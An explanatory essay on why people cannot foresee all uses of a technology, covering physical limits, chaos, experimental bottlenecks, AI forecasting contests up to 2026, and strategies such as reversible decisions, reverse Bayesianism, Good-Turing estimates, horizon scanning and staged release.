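Some limits on the uses of technology apply to every agent, while others apply only to people who lack a particular idea, fact or instrument. People can easily mistake the second kind for the first. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe calculated that a light microscope cannot separate two points much less than half a wavelength apart, or about 200 nanometres. His calculation was correct, but it assumes that both points shine at once. For more than a century, most biologists assumed that they would never see the finer structures of living cells with visible light. From the 1990s, Stefan Hell and others found ways to make neighbouring molecules glow at different times, so that a microscope could record them one after another. Without breaking any law of optics, such microscopes now show details a few tens of nanometres across.

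### Physical law

The most secure limits come from conservation laws, such as the law that energy never appears from nothing. Physicists have revised their theories several times since the nineteenth century, but they have kept this law. Clarke's imaginary scientist of 1890 was right that energy must have a source, but he dismissed the idea of energy from uranium because he wrongly thought he knew all the sources.

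New theories in physics also have to agree with the old ones wherever people have already tested the old ones. Chemists in 1890 thought that burning coal left the total mass unchanged. According to relativity, the energy that escapes takes some mass with it, about a third of a microgram for each kilogram of coal. The chemists' rule was wrong by roughly one part in ten billion of the total mass, far too little to affect anything they did with it.

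The same reasoning supports the claim that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Removing one proton from a lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts, while a chemical reaction supplies a few electronvolts per atom. The claim would be wrong only if chemists had missed an effect about a million times larger than the ones they measure every day.

A claim that something is impossible is much weaker when it covers methods nobody has tried. Even a familiar material can have unknown properties. Chemists had worked with uranium for a century before Henri Becquerel noticed in 1896 that it gives off radiation. Physical law limits every agent, but it more often rules out one way of achieving a purpose than the purpose itself. Some purposes do seem impossible by any method. Nobody can send a message faster than light if relativity is right, or power a ship using only heat from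 a sea that is the same temperature everywhere.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. Suppose a forecaster's starting error is e, the error doubles every d days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts for

d × log₂(E/e) days.

If a forecast starts with an error of a quarter of a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast fails when the error reaches 8 degrees, then the forecast lasts five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times better allow only ten more doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, so the forecast lasts 30 days. Instruments a million times better extend it to 50 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error of about 10^−54 degrees. No instrument could achieve that, because the temperature of a body of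 air is an average over a limited number of moving molecules and is not defined to that many decimal places.

The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small disturbances, such as gusts, grow much faster than large ones, such as storms. Suppose the last doubling of the error before the forecast fails takes five days, the one before it three, and each earlier one 60% as long as the one after it. Five doublings then take about 11.5 days. Ten more add only about one day, and the total can never exceed 12.5 days, however small the first error is. Under these conditions, perfect measurements would extend the forecast only slightly further than very good ones.

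Lorenz's work led to the usual estimate that detailed weather forecasts can be useful for about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges this figure. The researchers ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on past weather and adjusted the starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had happened later. The resulting forecasts were skilful to at least 33 days. The improvement was smaller when they put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, an independent model. The adjustments had therefore partly corrected errors in the measurements and partly just compensated for faults in GraphCast.

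The researchers needed to know the later weather to find the right starting point, so nobody can make a real forecast this way. The result is evidence that good enough starting conditions exist, at least for the model, but the model may be more predictable than the real atmosphere. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors in Pangu-Weather did not grow as fast as they do in physics-based models, so an AI model can miss the effect behind Lorenz's limit.

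AI has improved actual forecasts by much less. In tests published in 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast did better than the leading European system on 97% of the measures compared, for forecasts of up to 15 days. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone paths gave roughly 12 hours of extra warning. Before AI models, forecasts of three to ten days had been improving by about a day per decade. These gains are valuable, but they all fall within the two weeks.

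Chaos limits every agent, but it only rules out uses that need an exact prediction far ahead. An agent that can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need such a prediction. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided, so a computer keeps them level by adjusting the controls many times a second. Sensitivity to small changes can also be useful. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers wanted to send an old satellite to a comet, but it had little fuel left. They gave it small pushes at points where its path was very sensitive and used several passes of the Moon to magnify the effect. The satellite reached the comet in 1985.

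### Facts that somebody has to measure

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. No theory of the time predicted this effect, called superconductivity, which hospital scanners now use in their magnets. His laboratory was the only one in the world that could make the liquid helium needed to get mercury that cold, so nobody else could have discovered the effect in the same way.

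A cleverer physicist probably could not have deduced superconductivity in 1911, because nobody yet knew quantum mechanics. Physicists knew the relevant laws by 1930, but they did not derive the effect from them until 1957. Better reasoning might have saved much of that time. How far better reasoning can replace experiments depends on how many useful facts are already implied by what people know, as superconductivity was in 1930.

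Eliezer Yudkowsky took a very optimistic view in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. He imagined a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, and thought it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In three frames, or about a fifteenth of a second, a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about that distance by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom, while a webcam's pixel might cover a millimetre. The superintelligence might think of Einstein's theory, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but it could not determine from those frames whether the theory was true.

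In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and what else, such as data, runs short once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with no planes left, for example, gains little from more pilots. He adds that a hard constraint may loosen over time, because intelligence can also be used to invent better experiments. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He was imagining millions of AI systems that think 10 to 100 times faster than people, so a tenfold speed-up implies that he expected things other than thinking to slow them down a lot.

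Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but not to zero. Suppose 1,000 compounds are equally likely to be the one that works, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or 42 years. If the compounds can be mixed, testing half of the remaining candidates together each time would take at most ten tests. No agent could always find the right compound with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. An agent can do better only if it already has evidence against some of the compounds. Equipment can also make up for poor reasoning, since a thousand laboratories could test all the compounds in the first month.

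Both sides of the dispute can cite protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments that could take months or years, which made many further experiments unnecessary. But it could do this only because it had learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had measured over half a century.

An agent that knows the relevant laws may still need to measure, because the calculation may be too long. An ordinary computer may need 2^300 numbers to describe 300 interacting electrons exactly, even if each electron has only two possible states. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that work well for many materials. When the approximations work badly, it is often quicker to make the material and test it. A large quantum computer could do some of these calculations directly,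 so this obstacle depends partly on an agent's equipment.

Other experiments are slow because they study slow processes. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to last until some of the untreated patients develop dementia. Researchers can shorten it if a blood test shows early who will become ill, but someone first has to follow patients for years to establish that the test is reliable.

### Planning among other people

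Whether a use catches on depends on many people's decisions, which may be even harder to predict than the weather. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued from this that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term planning. Events become more uncertain the further ahead someone looks, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expected AI to be much more useful as an "AI engineer", doing work that people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software, than as an "AI CEO" setting a company's ten-year strategy.

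Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, where the average is about 5. Doctors scored 7.4, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman reasoned that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to leading a large organisation, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, and they don't. They doubted that companies were simply hiring the wrong people, because companies pay their leaders so much.

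The scores are weak evidence, because companies may choose leaders for their contacts or charm even if intelligence would also help. In the same data, the heads of larger companies score higher, from 5.8 in firms of 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the largest group. A reader also objected that science depends on long-term plans. Richard Hamilton had a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone could tell whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

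A planner can also revise a strategy as events unfold, as the computer in an unstable aircraft does. Barak and Edelman could accept this, because people with good short-term AI tools could revise their plans in the same way. Under their argument, a more capable agent could still find a great many technical uses, but it would have less of an advantage in knowing which of them people will want in twenty years.

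In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, made the more testable prediction that AI would not forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them using simple software. They thought that much of the uncertainty in world events was "irreducible error", which no skill could remove, and that trained people were already close to the limit.

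### AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters using Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For example, someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.2², or 0.04. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best AI model was 0.017 points behind the superforecasters, or about a year's progress, and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

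AI systems probably matched the superforecasters several months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so forecasters can rely less on looking up statistics.

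Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to use statistics to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although teams do better. An AI system may also simply be copying the market prices it is shown. In earlier tests, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The institute warned that its comparison was becoming less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

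Metaculus contests avoid the problem of old forecasts because people and AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means the two teams did equally well.

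| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead had almost disappeared by the summer, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

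An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Two months before the win, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at only 15%, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. Luck matters in a contest of about fifty questions, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Even so, some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting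 company.

Winnings measure accuracy less directly. The developer of one AI system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander pointed out that an AI can search hundreds of small markets every week for mistaken prices, so it can make far more than a person who forecasts equally well but has time for only a few.

### Is there a ceiling?

None of these results refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows for AI matching trained people but not going far beyond them. If they are right, the AI scores should now level off. Alexander expected it to start becoming clear by mid-2027 whether they are right, and gave about a 70% chance that AI would go well beyond the best people.

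One piece of evidence for a low ceiling on forecasting skill is a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football games and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched because predictable games would not attract viewers. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters improve on a simple baseline by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the improvement he calculated for sport.

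Alexander then estimated how much better the best possible forecaster might be, using earlier advances, such as chess programs' lead over people, as rough guides. For events that happen after a market of very good forecasters gives them a 50% chance, the best possible forecaster would, by his estimate, have given an average chance of between 54% and 62%. He admitted that these figures rest on loose analogies, but they suggest that even a forecaster far better than any person would remain unsure about most things.

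A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that chaos would limit prediction equally for people and AI, however intelligent the AI was. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, apparently replied that there must be a limit but nobody knows whether it is near. People cannot predict the weather on a particular day six months ahead, but they can predict it six days ahead far better than they could in 1990. They can also sometimes predict a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, months ahead.

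Unlike the weather, people may hear a forecast and react to it, which complicates predictions about them. Another reader gave the example of a forecast that colds will become much rarer, which might persuade building owners not to improve ventilation. Accurate forecasting is sometimes still possible. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that chance falls by one percentage point for every five in the published figure. A forecaster who publishes 25% will be right, because publishing that figure lowers the chance from 30% to 25%.

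The contests are weaker evidence of how well forecasters can foresee the uses of a technology. Most of their questions cover a few months, and forecasters don't have to think of the event themselves. Forecasts of uses are also often conditional, such as whether lasers will carry telephone calls if somebody makes clear enough glass. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts thought they were still behind the best human forecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, a few months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Understanding AI reported.

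### Fewer uses or later ones

Physical law and chaos permanently limit the uses an agent can find. No agent will build a perpetual motion machine or schedule an outdoor wedding three years ahead using a forecast of that day's weather.

Missing measurements and the huge number of combinations to search mostly delay uses. A more capable agent can shorten these delays by choosing better experiments or building better instruments. The unpredictability of other people also delays uses more often than it rules them out. A company that cannot tell which of five uses customers will want can offer all five and see what they buy. But delay can make some uses worthless, as when a vaccine takes three years to test and the epidemic ends after two.

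## How can people prepare for uses they cannot list?

A planner who cannot foresee how people will use a technology can wait and see, but by then the technology may be hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but Collingridge thought nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, towns and industries depended on the car.

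### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. If such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it costs little. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that this approach favours low fixed costs, many small units over a few large ones, and having more than one technology available. For example, an electricity company that adds small generators one at a time can stop after the third if demand falls, while a company halfway through building a huge power station has nothing useful until it finishes.

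The small generators may produce more expensive electricity, so this flexibility has a price. Suppose a factory costs $100 million, or $110 million in a design that is easy to convert. If something unforeseen forces a conversion, it will cost $200 million in the ordinary factory and $20 million in the flexible one. The flexible design costs $10 million more at the start and saves $180 million if the owner has to convert, so it is worth buying if the chance of a conversion is above 10/180, or about 6%. The owner only has to judge whether some reason to convert is at least that likely to arise, without knowing what the reason will be.

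Croy objected that nobody can fill in these figures when a technology is new. If people in 1908 could not anticipate air pollution, they could not have estimated what it would cost to monitor or correct. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, and paying for flexibility could delay an urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS. Croy proposed, more modestly, that when people know very little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure some are easy to correct. He also pointed out that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars.

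Controlling a technology late is also less hopeless than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that draws on about forty years of cases, describes how Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators acted. The regulators eventually made manufacturers clean the cars up, although people breathed the pollution in the meantime.

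### Why an ordinary list of possibilities is not enough

To decide how much flexibility to build into a plan, a planner needs some probability for things that nobody has thought of. But *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) shows that a standard list of states cannot represent unawareness, and illustrates this with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. The dog would have barked if a person had broken into the house, and the cat would have howled if a strange dog had got in. Neither animal made a sound. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but it doesn't occur to Watson that the silence means anything.

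| What happened | What Watson hears | What Watson then considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A person broke in | The dog barks | A person broke in |
| A dog got in | The cat howls | A dog got in |
| Nothing got in | Silence | All three |

Even in the bottom row, where Watson seems to be unaware of something, he has the concept of a burglar, because "a person broke in" is one of the possibilities he considers. An economist could describe a Watson who had never thought of burglars by deleting the top row, but that would also make break-ins impossible in the model, because the same list has to describe both the world and Watson's thoughts about it.

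Calling the bottom row "unawareness" doesn't help. If Watson is unaware of a human intruder exactly when nothing got in, then "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nothing got in" are the same event in the model. Watson can consider that nothing got in, so he can also think about the intruder he is supposed to be unaware of.

The owner in Schipper's example had never thought of a new use for the firm's product, just as a Watson might never have thought of burglars.

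### Making room for a new possibility

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010; final version 2013) describes how a person should revise probabilities after discovering a possibility they had missed. The person lowers all the old probabilities by the same proportion and gives the amount removed to the new possibility. If the new possibility gets a probability of δ, an old one that had probability p now has (1 − δ) × p.

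Suppose a firm has developed a plastic film and expects its main use to be either food packaging or greenhouse covers. A nurse then suggests wound dressings. The table shows the firm's new probabilities if it gives her idea a 25% or 50% chance.

| Main use | Before the suggestion | Dressings get 25% | Dressings get 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food packaging | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Greenhouse covers | 40% | 30% | 20% |
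| Wound dressings | Not on the list | 25% | 50% |

Packaging remains one and a half times as likely as greenhouse covers in every column. Karni and Vierø called their rule "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary Bayesian updating does the opposite, removing possibilities and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If the firm later learned that the film was useless for dressings, ordinary updating would return the probabilities to 60% for packaging and 40% for greenhouse covers.

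The rule is reasonable only if the new idea gives no information about the old ones. If the film suits dressings because it lets air through, it may be bad at keeping food fresh. The firm should then lower its estimate for packaging by more than the rule requires.

The rule also doesn't determine whether the firm should use the 25% column or the 50% column. Karni and Vierø accepted this, and replied that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where a person's starting probabilities should come from either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, showed how to work out the remaining probabilities when the results of different actions are independent, but a person still has to supply the probability of the new event. They also mention an experiment whose results were consistent with the rule.

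A cautious firm would set aside a share for "something else" before the nurse spoke. If it set aside 20%, that would leave 48% for packaging and 32% for greenhouse covers. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. They inferred from a person's choices how likely that person thinks such a discovery is, which doesn't tell a planner how likely it really is.

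### Estimating how much to reserve

A planner can get a rough figure from records of past uses. The statistician I. J. Good published a suitable rule in 1953, now called the Good-Turing rule because Alan Turing had the original idea. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives it as

chance that the next record is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds recorded exactly once) / (number of records).

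Suppose people have recorded 200 applications of a technology, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next application will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%, so about three of the next 20 should be of new kinds.

We can see why this works by removing one record at a time and checking whether the other 199 include its kind. For 30 of the records they do not, so each of those would have been a surprise if it had arrived last.

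The estimate doesn't show what the new uses will be, or whether they will be valuable, dangerous or trivial. It also depends on how finely people sort the records, because broader categories leave fewer categories with a single entry.

A more serious problem is that the rule treats every record as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Suppose all 200 records describe what eye surgeons do with lasers, and then telephone engineers start buying lasers. If the engineers account for a fifth of the next applications, and nine in ten of theirs are new kinds, the true chance of a new kind is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 90%, or 30%. That is twice the rule's estimate of 15%, and nobody could have worked out the engineers' rate from the surgeons' records.

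The estimate fails in the same way when a more capable user arrives. That user may find combinations that earlier users could not have found, or have tools they lacked, and the old records include neither. If every recorded kind of use had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even if the new user's first application was something nobody had seen. A user who wants to get round a rule will also look for uses not on the list. A planner can start a separate count for each new group of users, but this takes time, and the count goes out of date if the users keep getting more capable.

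### Watching for early signs

The National Research Council committee wrote its 2010 report for US defence and intelligence officials who worried about being surprised by new technologies. It proposed a permanent system that would keep collecting evidence and revising its forecasts, to reduce surprise rather than predict the future accurately.

Part of such a system depends on foreseeing the use, because its operators choose signposts, which are measurements that would show a known possibility coming closer. For example, someone who expects drivers to switch to electric cars can watch the prices of petrol and batteries. Exploratory engineering can also suggest signposts by showing which devices physical law allows.

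The operators can also look for anomalies without having a particular use in mind. If cancer specialists suddenly start ordering a sedative, its manufacturer can see that something has changed before learning why. But the manufacturer must keep records of who orders the drug, and somebody has to look at them. The committee calculated that checking a million pieces of data for links between pairs could take a trillion computations, and checking for links between groups of three could take a quintillion. In practice, people have to decide beforehand which data to compare, so even this method requires some idea of where new uses might appear.

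There is not much evidence about how well such systems work. US defence officials had commissioned one in 2007, but it had produced too little data for the committee to judge. Conservation biologists have kept a better record. In 2009 they listed 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife, and *Ten Years On* reports that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. This is a good result for a list of obscure topics, but like other scored forecasts, it leaves out important issues that nobody listed.

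A warning can also be useful without coming true. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports on a similar review of issues from 2016. Conservationists took up artificial intelligence faster than expected, while governments partly averted unregulated fishing in the central Arctic by agreeing to prevent it. Someone who judged warnings only by whether the predicted harm occurred would count the one about fishing as a mistake.

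Health agencies run similar systems and struggle with the number of candidates. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that Singapore's agency identified 1,703 new medical technologies between 2020 and 2023, more than one a day. They compared the technologies that the agency had assessed in depth with a Canadian agency's ten leading trends. Agreement between two such lists is only weak evidence that either is complete, because both agencies may overlook the same things. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes that the field still has no standard way to report how researchers find and select technologies, which makes systems hard to compare.

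### Asking outsiders to look

No single group can imagine every possibility, so the National Research Council committee wanted the public to propose ideas and experts to refine them. It argued that experts can miss solutions from neighbouring fields because they have had to specialise narrowly. The drug records support this, since practising clinicians found more than half of the new uses in one sample. A field can also depend too heavily on one expert. Genus and Stirling mention a prominent authority on lead in the 1930s whose work resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

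Software companies and governments have more direct evidence, because they pay outsiders to find ways of misusing their systems. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited people to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 registered, and they found 138 genuine flaws that the department hadn't known about. The program cost about $150,000.

The organiser of such a search doesn't need to foresee the use, but at least one participant must foresee it and be willing to report it. Programmers report flaws because they get paid and the organiser can check their reports quickly. Someone who discovers a profitable use for a chemical may prefer to keep it secret. The searchers also have to be roughly as capable as the people or machines that will later use the technology. A safe that a hundred amateurs fail to open may not stop a professional burglar. Software developers can now reduce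 this gap by having AI systems search their code before attackers do.

Collingridge also wanted decisions about technology to involve people who usually have no say in them. As Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify everyone a technology would affect. Identifying them is especially difficult when nobody knows what people will use the technology for.

### Restricting materials or access

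A regulator can sometimes prevent harm without knowing how people will use a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that governments have done well when the harm comes from a known flow of material or energy, even if the technology is new. A limit on exhaust fumes works the same way whether the driver is going to work or delivering a product that nobody has invented yet.

The American safety rules for thalidomide left room for unexpected beneficial uses. The FDA approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but allowed only registered doctors and pharmacists to supply it and required pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant. These rules covered every patient, whatever the disease, so they still applied when doctors prescribed thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a use the FDA did not approve until 2006.

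Limiting the source of a harm doesn't require anyone to foresee every use, but it does require them to know how the harm comes about. Manufacturers began to sell chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 for refrigerators, and later for spray cans and foam. Chemists didn't discover until the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFC production, which covered every use, including any they had not thought of. They later exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers, so they still had to list the uses they wanted to keep. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts trouble for regulators better than a new technology does.

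A restriction also fails if users can do without the restricted material. In the 2000s the United States and Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that illegal laboratories were turning into methamphetamine. Large producers in Mexico then switched to a method that used a different starting chemical. A more capable user is more likely to find such a substitute, so the safest restrictions are on materials that physical law makes necessary. For example, nobody can build an ordinary nuclear bomb without uranium, plutonium or some other material that can sustain a chain reaction.

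General-purpose technologies are harder to restrict. "Artificial intelligence" and "nanotechnology", both examples from the law review article, each cover many different activities, so a rule aimed at the name may block harmless work and miss dangerous work. A ban on all "nanotechnology" would cover the chips in every phone. Information is also harder to restrict than materials because people can copy it easily.

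### Releasing a technology in stages

Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and stop if something goes wrong. They don't need to predict what will happen at each stage, and the trials sometimes reveal an unexpected use, as they did with sildenafil.

A release stage with more users is likely to reveal more uses. Suppose one user in 1,000 would discover a certain dangerous use. A first stage with 100 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999^100), while one with 3,000 users has about a 95% chance. These figures assume that early users resemble later ones, but developers often choose early users they trust, who are less likely to try something harmful.

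A developer can also start with a weaker version. Until May 2000, the US government deliberately made the public signal from its GPS satellites less accurate, so that a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. This limited every civilian use, including those officials had not thought of, and the government could end the restriction whenever it chose. But it held back harmless uses too, such as guiding drivers through city streets. Engineers partly overcame the restriction by placing receivers at known locations, measuring the error in the signal and broadcasting corrections to receivers nearby.

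Scientists have sometimes paused between stages. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody could say how dangerous they were. The work resumed under new laboratory safety rules, and no disaster followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that this may show good management or only good luck. The pause was relatively easy to arrange because the researchers were a small community and depended heavily on public money. The same article describes a pause in US funding for experiments that could make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. People can pause work without naming a future use, but they have to suspect a danger first.

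Releasing a technology in stages protects people only if they can stop or reverse an early stage, and a small release is not always reversible. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads to breed and release against beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million cane toads.
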